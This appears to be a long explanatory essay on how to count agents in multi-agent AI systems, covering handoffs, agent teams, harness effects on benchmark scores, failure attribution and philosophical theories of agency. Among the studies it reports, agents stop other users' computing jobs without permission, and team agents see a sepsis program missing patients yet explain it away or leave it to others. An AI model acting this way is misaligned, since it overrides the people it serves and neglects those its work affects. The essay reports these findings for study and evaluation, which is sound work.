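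The predictions are close, but the test is easier than it looks. The model predicted a crossover at 10 transactions and the shortest ledger had 20, so the experiment never tested a case in which the single agent should win. The measured handoff cost is uncertain enough that it could be zero. Anchan and Sen settled the details of the analysis after all the runs were complete, although they did not use the split system's results in the calculation.

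Their most important point for counting agents is that a single agent can get the same benefit by resetting its own context. If it clears its history after every five transactions and continues from a note, it has the same short contexts and the same handoff overhead. In their words, "the second agent is incidental". The split system in the 100-transaction test consisted of 20 conversations with one model. It reconciled 10% of the ledgers, whether we call it 20 agents or one agent that restarted 19 times. Coding agents such as Codex already do something similar when they replace a long history with a shorter one.

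Anchan and Sen also cite an audit in which how the work was divided mattered more than using several agents. The task was tracking investors' transactions through long price tables. Automated multi-agent frameworks gained at most 6.6 points, while an expert-designed division with separate agents for each investor raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5. The same division raised the older GPT-4o's score only from 22.1 to 22.6, because that model fails even when the context is short.

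Several agents can also attempt the same step and vote on the answer, but agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Voting therefore corrects fewer errors than it would if the agents failed independently. Suppose each attempt fails 5.5% of the time, and the correlation between failures is 0.12. If the correlation comes from occasional errors that all the agents share, the group will be wrong about 0.7% of the time even with unlimited voters. With other patterns of shared error, it could be wrong up to 3.1% of the time.

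### Subagents with clear inputs and outputs

How much a handoff hurts performance depends partly on whether both sides know what to pass along. This may explain why, in tests by Piriyakulkij and colleagues, subagents beat skills only when the instruction packages specified inputs and outputs. The tests used SkillsBench, a benchmark of 87 long tasks with instruction packages written by people.

The researchers created packages with explicit "contracts" by running GPT-5.3 Codex three times on every task and having another AI tool turn the successful runs into step-by-step instructions. This worked for 64 of the 87 tasks, and the published comparison covers only those. With the new packages, the smaller models gained the most from using subagents.

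For the stronger models, subagents also shortened the longest context in a run on more than 80% of the tasks. Adding descriptions of irrelevant tools to the context lowered accuracy more slowly with subagents than with skills. The results for weaker models are harder to interpret, since some of their skill runs had short contexts only because the model gave up early.

The comparison between subagents and skills is fair because both used the same packages. The evidence that the contracts made the difference is weaker, because the new packages differed from the old ones in content as well as format and came from successful attempts at the tasks in the test. A company writing instructions for a job no agent has done yet could not count on packages this good.

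### Whose job is it to check the whole?

Splitting a task can also change what agents treat as their responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one coding agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The manager divided each job into eight modules and assigned one to each coder. The coders could read one another's files but not exchange messages.

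One job was to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions said to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to at most $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000, and a missed case was fatal. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27, which would exceed the cost limit, so no program could meet both goals.

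The teams' programs caught fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study. It was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. The gap doesn't always grow with capability, though. In a second job, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17.

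Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the social psychology term for people's tendency to do less about a problem that others could also deal with. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the records of each run and note whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. An agent that had finished its module might see the harm and explain it away, or leave it to someone else.

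Across the five models, the single agent caught an estimated 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than the team. Controlling for testing, noticing and fixing reduced the difference to 4 points, so these behaviours account for about 84% of it. This relationship is a correlation, and the model that labelled the records knew how each run had turned out. For the recommender, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

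Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task, but not consistently across the two tasks. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and make one of the eight coders responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the single agent's range.

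The repaired team still had nine agents with separate contexts, so the number of agents alone did not cause the gap. In the original team, no coder was responsible for the whole program. A single agent has that responsibility because its assignment is the whole job. Using the single agent as the standard is a choice, though, because the two goals were designed to conflict, and a hospital that cared more about the budget might prefer the team's program.

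The pattern was less consistent outside programming. Teams of 11 or 12 agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. On an ethics scale, Opus 4.1 had a clear gap, Opus 4.7 had some gaps, and the other models had smaller ones. An ethics lead with authority over the team removed the gap for Opus 4.1.

### One agent for each user

All of those agents worked for the same client. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents with different principals, the people they act for. In its 77 scenarios, several users wanted more of something than there was to share. In some runs, one coordinating agent served everyone. In others, each user had a separate agent, and the agents either could or could not message one another.

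The largest gaps appeared when 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget. The table gives the value of the completed jobs as a percentage of the best possible total.

| Model | One coordinator | One agent per user, with messages | One agent per user, no messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

As teams grew, many agents did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. By contrast, agents running on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Those interventions often raised the total score, though they presumably did not satisfy the users whose jobs were stopped. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the result at every team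 size.

The coordinator was a single agent and also knew what every user wanted, and these two advantages are hard to separate. Medical clinic scenarios give some idea of which mattered more. Urgent patients needed appointments on a full calendar, and in half of the scenarios the facts about a patient arrived over several calls. Opus 5's team then booked 70% of patients successfully, and its coordinator booked 85%. For 80% of the patients the team missed, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. Paliskara and colleagues conclude that the agents often had enough information but failed to act on it.

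Across all the clinic scenarios, Opus 5's agents succeeded less often when they could message one another (69.5%) than when they could not (81.0%), although the agents without messaging could still read shared patient notes. The success rate with messaging rose from 70.5% to 95.3% when the researchers gave every agent clearer instructions, which were to insist on a same-day appointment, use information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. That is higher than the coordinator's 84.3%, but the coordinator did not have those instructions.

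In a fourth setting, personal assistants placed a group food order or booked a trip together, and one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. A coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as a team that could exchange messages. In 94 to 99% of the runs that ended in an order or booking, that user's agent sent the request to the agent handling the purchase. But the purchasing agent had the request in its context in only 47 to 67% of those runs, because it often completed the checkout before reading its messages.

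The researchers reran the failed cases with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages. Opus 5's agents then honoured the request in 73% of those cases, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them unchanged. Letting only a designated lead check out made almost no difference, at 47%, because the lead could also place the order before reading all its messages.

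## What is the unit when an agent is tested?

The rule that blocked checkout changed only the software around the model, but Opus 5's agents then honoured 73% of the requests, up from 46%. A test score therefore describes a model together with its harness, tools and limits on time and spending. Leaderboards differ in which of these they report, and some list a system of several models as a single entry.

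### How leaderboards list their entries

Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of jobs that an AI does by typing commands, from training a small model to administering a server. Its leaderboard for version 2.1 ranks combinations of a model and an "agent", which here means the harness, such as OpenAI's Codex CLI or Terminal-Bench's own Terminus 2. The 13 rows contain seven models but only four agents. Claude Code counts as the same agent whether it runs Anthropic's Opus 4.7 or GLM 5.1, a model from another company.

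Other leaderboards give more detail. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* adds each run's effort setting, total tokens and cost. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* gives the cost, tokens and time per task. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) lists the harness, model and cost, though the team has paused adding new models. The HAL team declared one of its benchmarks, CORE-Bench, solved after running Claude Opus 4.5 in a harness based on Claude Code instead of its own. Manual grading raised the score from the automatic 77.8% to 95.5%, so the new harness was not the only reason for the result.

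Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* leaderboard lists each model only with the agent that scored best, so it is easy to mistake the pair's score for the model's. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports that GPT-5.4 mini scored 57.8% in Codex CLI and 37.8% in Terminus 2 on the older version 2.0 of the benchmark. Under Epoch AI's rule, only the higher score would appear.

Scores can differ even when the model and harness are the same. Terminal-Bench reports 83.4% for GPT-5.5 in Codex, five points more than for the same model in Terminus 2. Vals AI reports 57.3% for GPT-5.5 in Codex, 19 points less than in Terminus 2. Vals AI's Codex runs took about half as long as its Terminus 2 runs, so they may have used a lower effort setting, but its table doesn't list effort settings.

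The version of the benchmark matters too. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench repaired 28 of the 89 tasks, some of which had allowed too little time or memory for a valid solution. Claude Opus 4.6's score then rose from 58.0% to 70.1% in Claude Code but only from 62.9% to 63.8% in Terminus 2, which reversed the ranking of the two harnesses for that model.

### How much does the harness change the score?

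Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, ran three models in three harnesses on 100 software-fixing tasks. The minimal harness had no context compression, retries or checks. The improved one added compression and retries, and the full one also checked each step and could return to an earlier state. These are the percentages of tasks solved, averaged over two runs:

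| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. A different model also ranked first in each harness.

*MedicalHarness* (2026) gives a way to divide up such scores. Let μ be the average of the whole table, αₘ the amount by which model m is above or below that average, and βₕ the same for harness h. A run's score is then:

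score = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + ε

The term γₘₕ is the effect specific to a pairing of model and harness, and ε is the variation between repeated runs. In the table above, the average μ is 58.1, GLM-5.1 is 0.1 points above average and the full harness is 5.1 points above. Those figures predict 63.2% for GLM-5.1 in the full harness, but it scored 65.5%. The difference of about 2.3 points may come from the pairing, but with only two runs of 100 tasks, it could also be luck.

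In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) focus mainly on the role of luck in test results. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On 45 hard software tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Switching models changed 26%. No harness was consistently best.

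Liu and Han did find large effects in particular pairs. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on a larger set of tasks. One likely cause is that OpenCode does not ask the model to continue when a response hits the length limit, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much in the most expensive harness as in the cheapest, with no detectable gain in tasks solved.

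The choice of models explains more of the disagreement between the two papers than the sophistication of the harnesses does. Averaged over four models, mini-SWE-agent came within 0.2 points of Claude Code on the larger set, even though it gives the model a single tool and never compresses its history. Zhang and colleagues deliberately picked three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard, so changing the model could make little difference to their results. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared systems across many benchmarks and found that the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses. Whether the model or the harness matters more depends on how different the models and harnesses in the test are.

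The harness can also affect a test of safe conduct. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on banking rules. One, qwen3.8-flash-next, handled 93.6% of cases correctly with a reviewer in the harness, and 82.1% when it had to search for the bank's policy. It was the most compliant of the four in the reviewer harness and the least compliant in the search harness. The overall evidence that harness effects differ between models was only suggestive (p = 0.07), but a bank that tested with one harness and deployed with another could still choose the wrong model.

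The paper treats the reviewer as part of the harness, although other researchers would call it a second agent. Zhang and colleagues similarly classify adding a search subagent as a change to a system's tools. That subagent raised scores on one software benchmark by about two points. A test report could describe this change as a better harness or as a second agent, depending on how its writers use those terms.

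### A swarm in one row

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 can direct a swarm of up to 100 subagents. A leaderboard that listed the swarm as one system would give it one row, the same as build A. Vals AI's 41.95% score for Kimi K2.5 comes from running the model in Terminus 2, so it doesn't measure the swarm.

GitHub's Copilot Fusion is already ranked as one system. It selects and coordinates models from several companies for each task, and sometimes uses only one. GitHub (2026) reports that it solved 71.2% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1, 5.4 points more than Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Snorkel AI's summary of the ranking lists the system alongside those two individual models.

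This is a reasonable way to compare products as long as the costs cover the whole system. Artificial Analysis' *GitHub Copilot Fusion orchestrates Anthropic and OpenAI models* (2026) reports that Copilot Fusion cost $5.59 and used 7.2 million tokens per task on Artificial Analysis' coding index. Opus 5.5 in Claude Code scored two points higher, but cost $11.42 and used about twice as many tokens per task. A buyer can use these figures without knowing how many agents ran, but a researcher can't use them to tell whether coordination helped, because the models, the harness and the amount of computing all differ.

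Competitors on a leaderboard get the same tasks and grading, and may also get the same time limit. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, allows eight hours for every task. But in those eight hours, 100 subagents running in parallel could do a total of 800 hours of work, while a single loop can do only eight.

Token use varies widely. On Snorkel AI's table for version 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5.5 used 19.4 billion tokens to solve 61.8% of the tasks, and GPT-6 Astra used 1.5 billion to solve 58.2%. A cap on steps doesn't necessarily equalise the work either. Liu and Han's cap counted only the steps of the main conversation, so any model calls by subagents were extra. To isolate the effect of splitting a task, researchers have to match the whole team's budget to the single agent's, as Kim and colleagues did with loop iterations.

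The number of attempts can differ too, even when every competitor officially gets one. Suppose a single loop solves a task 40% of the time. A swarm starts five such loops, and a perfect checker submits a correct answer if there is one. If the loops fail independently, the swarm succeeds with probability:

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92

The leaderboard would show 40% for the loop and 92% for the swarm, with one attempt listed for each, even though the swarm made five attempts within its one. The actual gain would be smaller, because a real checker would miss some correct answers and loops that share a model would often fail together.

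### Five subagents that are each right 90% of the time

Now suppose that a job needs all five subagents to succeed, each does so 90% of the time, and their failures are independent. The whole job succeeds with probability:

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

Over 1,000 jobs, about 4,500 of the 5,000 subagent runs succeed, but only about 590 of the jobs do. The reported success rate would be 90% per agent but 59% per system.

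Suppose a system has five subagents, each independently right 90% of the time, and a report is good only if all five are right. A manager who sees only the per-agent figure will expect nine good reports in ten and get about six. The per-system figure of 59% doesn't show a developer what to fix. Four subagents that never fail and a fifth that is right 59% of the time would give the same figure, but only the fifth would need work. The average success rate per agent in that system would be 91.8%, so even both averages together would barely distinguish the two systems.

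The per-agent average also depends on what counts as one agent. If the developer counts two of the five equally reliable subagents as one agent, that agent is right 81% of the time. The average over the four agents then falls from 90% to 87.75%, although the same 590 jobs succeed.

The number of jobs that succeed also depends on whether the subagents fail on the same ones. If all five always failed on the same jobs, 900 of the 1,000 jobs would succeed, but only 500 would if no two ever failed on the same job. Anchan and Sen describe how copies of one model tend to fail together. This helps when a job needs every subagent, because fewer jobs then fail.

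The gap between the two reports widens as the team grows. Suppose a job needs all 100 of its subagents to succeed, and their failures are independent. If each subagent succeeds 90% of the time, the team will complete fewer than three jobs in 100,000. Each would have to succeed 99.9% of the time for the team to complete 90% of its jobs. If the job needed only one of the 100 to succeed, it would almost never fail, even with each subagent at 90%. Readers can learn very little from a per-agent score unless the report also explains how the agents' results combine.

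### Which agent caused the failure?

When a job fails, developers want to know which agent and which step caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tested whether a language model can identify both from a log. It compared three methods. For a log of 64 steps, the model can read the whole log in one call, check one step at a time until it finds a mistake (up to 64 calls), or repeatedly choose the half that contains the mistake (six calls).

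All three methods need a log that already assigns each step to an agent. They also need a definition of the responsible step, and later papers define it differently. Suppose the querying agent leaves out the northern region at step 1, the drafting agent writes up the incomplete table at step 2, and the emailing agent sends the report at step 3. The drafting agent or the emailing agent could have noticed the gap and asked for the missing figures.

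*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) looks for steps whose correction would have prevented the failure. Here, correcting any of the three steps would have prevented it. The paper's convention is to attribute the failure to the earliest such step, which makes the querying agent responsible.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead looks for the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. The report could still have been fixed until it was emailed, so the emailing agent is responsible. *ASCon* (2026) allows several faulty agents, each with its own steps and types of failure, so it could name all three. An attribution program's answer could get full marks under one definition and none under another.

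*Error-Propagation Modeling* also assumes that exactly one agent acts at each step. That fits builds B and E, and build C if its main loop waits for its subagents. In build D, three loops run at the same time, so someone has to merge their histories into a single sequence before the definition applies.

The number of agents also affects how impressive an accuracy figure is. A program that guesses at random among three agents will be right a third of the time. If the same log is counted as having only one agent, the program will be right every time. Accuracy at finding the step doesn't have this problem, because the number of agents doesn't change the number of steps in the log.

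Other researchers classify failures by type. According to Kim and colleagues, Cemri and colleagues identified 14 ways in which multi-agent systems fail, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Cohen's kappa measures how often two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If chance alone would make the raters agree half the time, a kappa of 0.88 means they agreed 94% of the time. This is high agreement, but only about types of failure. Raters can agree that an agent ignored a message without considering whether the sender and the receiver were really two agents.

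### Do failures between agents disappear if there is only one?

Suppose the querying subagent in build C reads in the database that sales are in thousands of dollars, but returns the numbers without the unit. The drafting subagent then reports sales of $4,200 instead of $4.2 million. Most people would call this a failure of communication between agents.

Someone who regards build C as one agent with three options would have to call this error something else, perhaps a memory failure, but the cause would be the same: the unit was in one context and never reached the other. The remedy would still be to require units in the querying subagent's output. A single agent that clears its own history between stages could also leave the unit out of its note to itself.

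Rebuilding the system, unlike redescribing it, can change which failures are possible. In build A, the database's description of the column stays in the context while the model drafts the report. The model may still overlook the description, but it can't be lost in a message between contexts. To check whether this kind of loss is possible, a developer should look for places where information has to pass from one context to another, which doesn't require deciding how many agents there are.

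Some failures between agents involve competing claims between people as well as missing information. In the computing-budget scenarios, for example, one researcher's agent stopped another researcher's job. Treating all the agents as one system might make the total score easier to report, but it would hide whose claim lost.

### What a test report should state

Zhang and colleagues propose that every benchmark entry include a "Harness Card". It would cover the software environment and budgets, tools, context handling, the loop and its retry rules, logging, checks on the output, and permissions. To make a count of agents reproducible, a report also needs the number of configurations and runs, and has to say which of them each limit and each total includes. A report on build C might look like this, with invented limits:

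| Item | Entry for build C |
|---|---|
| Success | All four managers receive a report with the correct figures |
| Model | One, with its exact version and effort setting |
| Harness | Name, version and any changed settings |
| Configurations | Four: the main loop and three subagents |
| Runs per job | Four, with at most two open at once |
| Information passed | Each subagent receives one request and returns one message |
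| Limits | 20 turns for each loop; $2 and one hour for the whole job |
| Usage | Tokens and cost of all four runs; time from request to finished job |
| Attempts | One per job, with no selection among several answers |
| Repetitions | The whole test three times, with each result |

Repeated runs let a reader compare any difference between two systems with the difference between two runs of the same system, as Liu and Han recommend. Results on a public benchmark also need the benchmark's version number. The first digit of Terminal-Bench's version number now changes whenever a revision requires developers to rerun their agents, for example because the time limit or the tasks have changed.

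In a swarm, the main agent may start three subagents for one task and 100 for the next, so testers should report both the median and the maximum number of runs per task. They should also log an identifier for each run and record which run started it. Another tester can then use the same logs to count by run, by configuration or by whole system.

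## What makes a system one agent in theories of agency?

A tester can report configurations, runs and whole systems without deciding which of them is the agent. Philosophers, economists and biologists have tried to say what makes something one agent, mostly with people, animals and organisations in mind. Their theories base an agent's unity on a goal, a way of responding to the world, a boundary or a set of judgments. They mostly agree that a mouse is one agent, but they disagree about how many agents there are when two people share a goal, which is the kind of case where a rule for counting would be useful.

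### One set of beliefs and desires

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that we can predict what a thing will do from its physics, from what its designer built it to do, or from the beliefs and desires we would expect it to have. He calls these the physical, design and intentional stances. On this view, a thing is an agent if the intentional stance is a useful way to explain and predict it. Nobody could work out a chess player's next move from the physics of the player's brain, but we can narrow it down a great deal by assuming that the player knows the rules and wants to win.

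This suggests counting one agent for each set of beliefs and desires that the predictions require. Predicting two chess players requires two sets, because one wants White to win and the other wants Black to win. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs are a harder case, because a single desire to get the sofa to the van predicts almost everything they do. A second set becomes necessary when one of them stops for a child whom the other cannot see.

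The main objection is that we can attribute a goal to anything. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°, which we could describe as wanting the room to be at 20°. We could equally describe a rock as wanting to roll downhill, or as wanting to convince everyone that it is a rock. The paper also cites a result from research on inferring goals from behaviour, that if every outcome has a reward of zero, all behaviour is optimal.

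Dennett's emphasis on usefulness answers part of this objection. We can already predict from the slope that the rock will roll downhill, so we have no reason to attribute a wish to it. But usefulness doesn't always give a single count of agents. A firm's wish for profit may be the best guide to its prices, while an employee's wishes are the best guide to when they take a holiday. Whether to count the firm, its employees or both depends on which behaviour we want to predict.

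### A shared payoff with divided information

People carrying a sofa together want the same thing but know different things. Economists call such a group a team. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, presented the team as a particularly simple organisation with which to begin the scientific study of organisations. Marschak and Roy Radner's 1972 book, as quoted in *Economic Analysis of Teams* (2006), defines a team as an organisation whose members have only common interests. Radner's dictionary entry (2018) places team theory between the study of individual decisions and game theory, because team members share interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information.

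Let x be the state of the world, and let member i observe yᵢ and choose an action by the rule αᵢ. Everyone receives the same payoff u, so the best the team can do on average is:

V(team) = max over α₁, …, αₙ of E[u(α₁(y₁), …, αₙ(yₙ), x)]

As in Ao and colleagues' networks of agents, a single decision-maker with all the observations can do at least as well as the team, because it could follow any rule the team could.

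Suppose Ruth and Ben run umbrella shops in two towns and share all their profits. Each morning it rains in each town with probability ½, independently of the other, and each of them sees only the local weather. They share one delivery van, which earns £1,000 if it goes to a rainy town and nothing if it goes to a dry one. If both send for it, the depot cancels both requests.

A manager who knew the weather in both towns would earn £1,000 whenever it rained in at least one of them, for an average of £750 a day. Ruth and Ben can average at most £500 without communicating. They reach £500 if each sends for the van whenever it rains locally, which earns the £1,000 only on days when exactly one town is wet. They also reach it if Ruth sends for the van whenever her town is wet and Ben never does. Now suppose Ruth phones Ben each morning to report her weather. She sends for the van if her town is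 wet, and Ben sends for it if only his is wet. They then average £750, although Ruth never learns the weather in Ben's town.

A team therefore does as well as a single decision-maker when each member knows enough to take the action the single decision-maker would have chosen for them. Identical information is sufficient for this but not necessary. Ruth and Ben could also do without the phone if they had two vans, because each shop's best choice would then depend only on its own weather. Larger organisations can share information selectively. Arrow and Radner (1979), in *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams*, analysed an arrangement where a resource manager acts on full information while local managers know only about their own processes.

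Using team theory to count agents is a problem because it assumes the members from the start. The calculation begins with a list of who controls each decision and who observes what. It would be the same if Ruth and Ben were two halves of one animal with no nerves between them, so it shows that dividing the information costs £250 a day, but not that there are two agents.

The theory also depends on the shared payoff. If Ruth and Ben each kept the profits from their own shop, both would want the van when it rained in both towns, and a phone call would not make them act as one agent.

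### Changing course when the world changes

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) try to identify decision-makers by experiment instead of assuming in advance what they are. They define an agent as a system that would change how it chooses its actions if those actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change the price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to it. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change its shape if the pipe were wider.

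Their simplest example has a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right (D), which affects where it ends up (X), which affects whether it gets the cheese (U):

D → X → U

The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

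pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

An experimenter can change the ice or move the cheese, give the mouse enough trials to learn about the change, and see whether it chooses differently.

| Conditions | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance if it chooses left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: p = 0.75, q = 0.9 | 70% | 30% | Right |
| Cheese usually on the left: q = 0.1 | 30% | 70% | Left |
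| Mouse usually slips: p = 0.25 | 30% | 70% | Left |

A mouse that learns about these changes will switch sides in both cases. Kenton and colleagues record this by adding a second layer to the graph, with one node for the mouse's decision rule, one for the ice and one for the cheese's placement. Arrows from the ice and cheese nodes to the decision-rule node show that the rule depends on both.

A further test separates the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. Suppose the experimenter stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets the cheese. The mouse then has no reason to adjust to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means. The cheese is its goal, or "utility", and D is a decision because the rule behind it responds to that goal. The procedure then counts agents by assigning all decisions that respond to the same utility to one agent.

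Under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would behave the same way if someone replaced the heater it controls with a cooler. But the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, the training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally is not once training has ended.

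The most serious objection for counting is that the procedure merges agents who share a goal. Kenton and colleagues show this with an "assistance game", in which a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences but can learn about them only by watching the human. Because the robot and the human have the same utility, the procedure assigns all their decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues call this result incorrect and suggest that a condition on what each agent can recall might separate the two. The procedure would also count Ruth and Ben as one agent, with or without the phone.

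The procedure can also miss an agent. In another of the paper's examples, one agent's choice affects its own payoff only through the other agent's response, and the procedure classifies that choice as an ordinary event. Kenton and colleagues' proof that the procedure is correct excludes both examples by assumption.

### A system that maintains its own boundary

Someone still has to choose the variables in a causal graph. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) argues that what makes a genuine agent a unit must not depend on an observer's choice. We can call a table, a pen and a lamp a "workplace", but only because the grouping is useful to us. If an agent were a unit only because an observer had grouped its parts, we would have to ask what made the observer a unit, and answering "another observer" would raise the same question again, without end. The paper concludes that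 an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings.

They add two more conditions. An agent must be an active source of its interaction with the environment, and it must regulate that interaction by its own norms. A kitten kept warm by its mother is an individual that needs warmth, but the mother is the active source of the warming. In a Parkinson's tremor, the person's body produces the movement but doesn't regulate it by any norm. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions, because it produces and repairs itself, drives its own movement and needs the food to survive.

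The full definition includes a criterion for what is part of the agent. A system is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other process in the network and helps to sustain at least one other. Any process cut off from the network would tend to run down. In a cell, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough to react. Sunlight may be essential to an organism, but it does not depend on the organism, so it belongs to the environment.

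Barandiaran and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion about machines from Kenton and colleagues. They say that a system that only optimises a function fixed from outside should not serve as a model of agency. A training process that optimises a reward chosen by its programmers therefore fails their test, although it passes Kenton and colleagues' causal test. They say that people usually call robots agents because the parts are bolted together or because the robot does something an observer finds useful. However, they do not require agents to be alive, and they allow that self-sustaining networks of habits or social processes could be agents.

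That allowance makes counting agents difficult, because a human body maintains itself and also contains cells that maintain themselves. Barandiaran and colleagues expect most natural agents to involve several such levels. They leave collective agency for later work and ask, without answering, whether tools or features of the environment that depend on an agent should count as part of it.

The mathematics also depends on an observer's choices. To count as an agent, a system must modulate the conditions of its interaction with the environment, as a diver does by jumping off a cliff. But the authors acknowledge that the modeller often decides whether a change counts as modulating those conditions or as part of the ordinary interaction.

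Tomczyk's *I Act Therefore I Live?* compares the self-maintenance approach with theories that define agency by intention, and applies both to groups and to combinations of humans and machines. Tomczyk argues that only the self-maintenance approach can show that such systems are autonomous agents. Whether such a system counts as an extra agent therefore depends on the choice of theory.

### Information carried into the future

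Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, look for a boundary in data, without requiring a membrane or any other particular mechanism. They propose that an individual is a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future. Let Sₙ be the state of the system at step n and Eₙ the state of its environment. Their main measure is:

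A* = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ) = H(Sₙ₊₁) − H(Sₙ₊₁ | Sₙ)

Here H(Sₙ₊₁) is the uncertainty about the system's next state, and H(Sₙ₊₁ | Sₙ) is the uncertainty that remains once we know its present state. The difference is the amount that the present reveals about the future, in bits. Krakauer and colleagues call this organismal individuality. Two further measures take account of the environment:

A = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ)

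nC = I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ)

Colonial individuality is the information that the system's state adds once the environment is known. Environmental determination is the information that the environment adds once the system's state is known.

A switch can illustrate all three. Suppose the switch is equally likely to start on or off, and its environment is a signal that is randomly on or off at each step.

| Rule for the switch | A* | A | nC |
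|---|---|---|---|
| Stay as it is | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Copy the signal | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Change whenever the signal is on | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In the last case, neither the switch nor the signal alone helps predict the next state, but together they determine it exactly. Krakauer and colleagues associate this kind of dependence with colonies, such as microbial colonies that regulate themselves through constant exchange with their surroundings. Individuality also comes in degrees. If the first switch keeps its state only 90% of the time, A* falls from 1 bit to about 0.53.

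One can look for an individual's boundary by including more or fewer variables in the system. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* points out that n variables can be split into a system and an environment in 2ⁿ − 2 ways, which is 1,022 for ten variables and over a billion for thirty.

However, the measure gives no reason to stop adding variables. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that both A* and A "can only grow or stay constant" as the system gets larger, so neither can locate a precise boundary. For example, two independent switches that never change each have an A* of 1 bit, and the pair has an A* of 2 bits, so by this measure the pair is a better individual than either switch alone.

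Krakauer and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for size. The result would then depend on the penalty chosen. With a flat penalty of half a bit per switch, for example, the pair would still score higher, at 1 bit to ½.

An earlier version of the paper, by Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), describes a more intuitive procedure, which tests whether an addition helps to predict the original system rather than how well the enlarged system predicts itself. For example, adding an animal's metabolism to a description of its movements helps us predict what it will do, while adding a second animal's limbs probably doesn't. This procedure would treat the two switches as separate. But it might include too much, because an animal's food supply helps to predict the animal's future and is not part of the animal.

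Under the stricter rule in *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, a group of species is an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does and if any addition makes the prediction worse. This rule needs a score that can fall when someone adds an irrelevant species, but A* never falls in that case.

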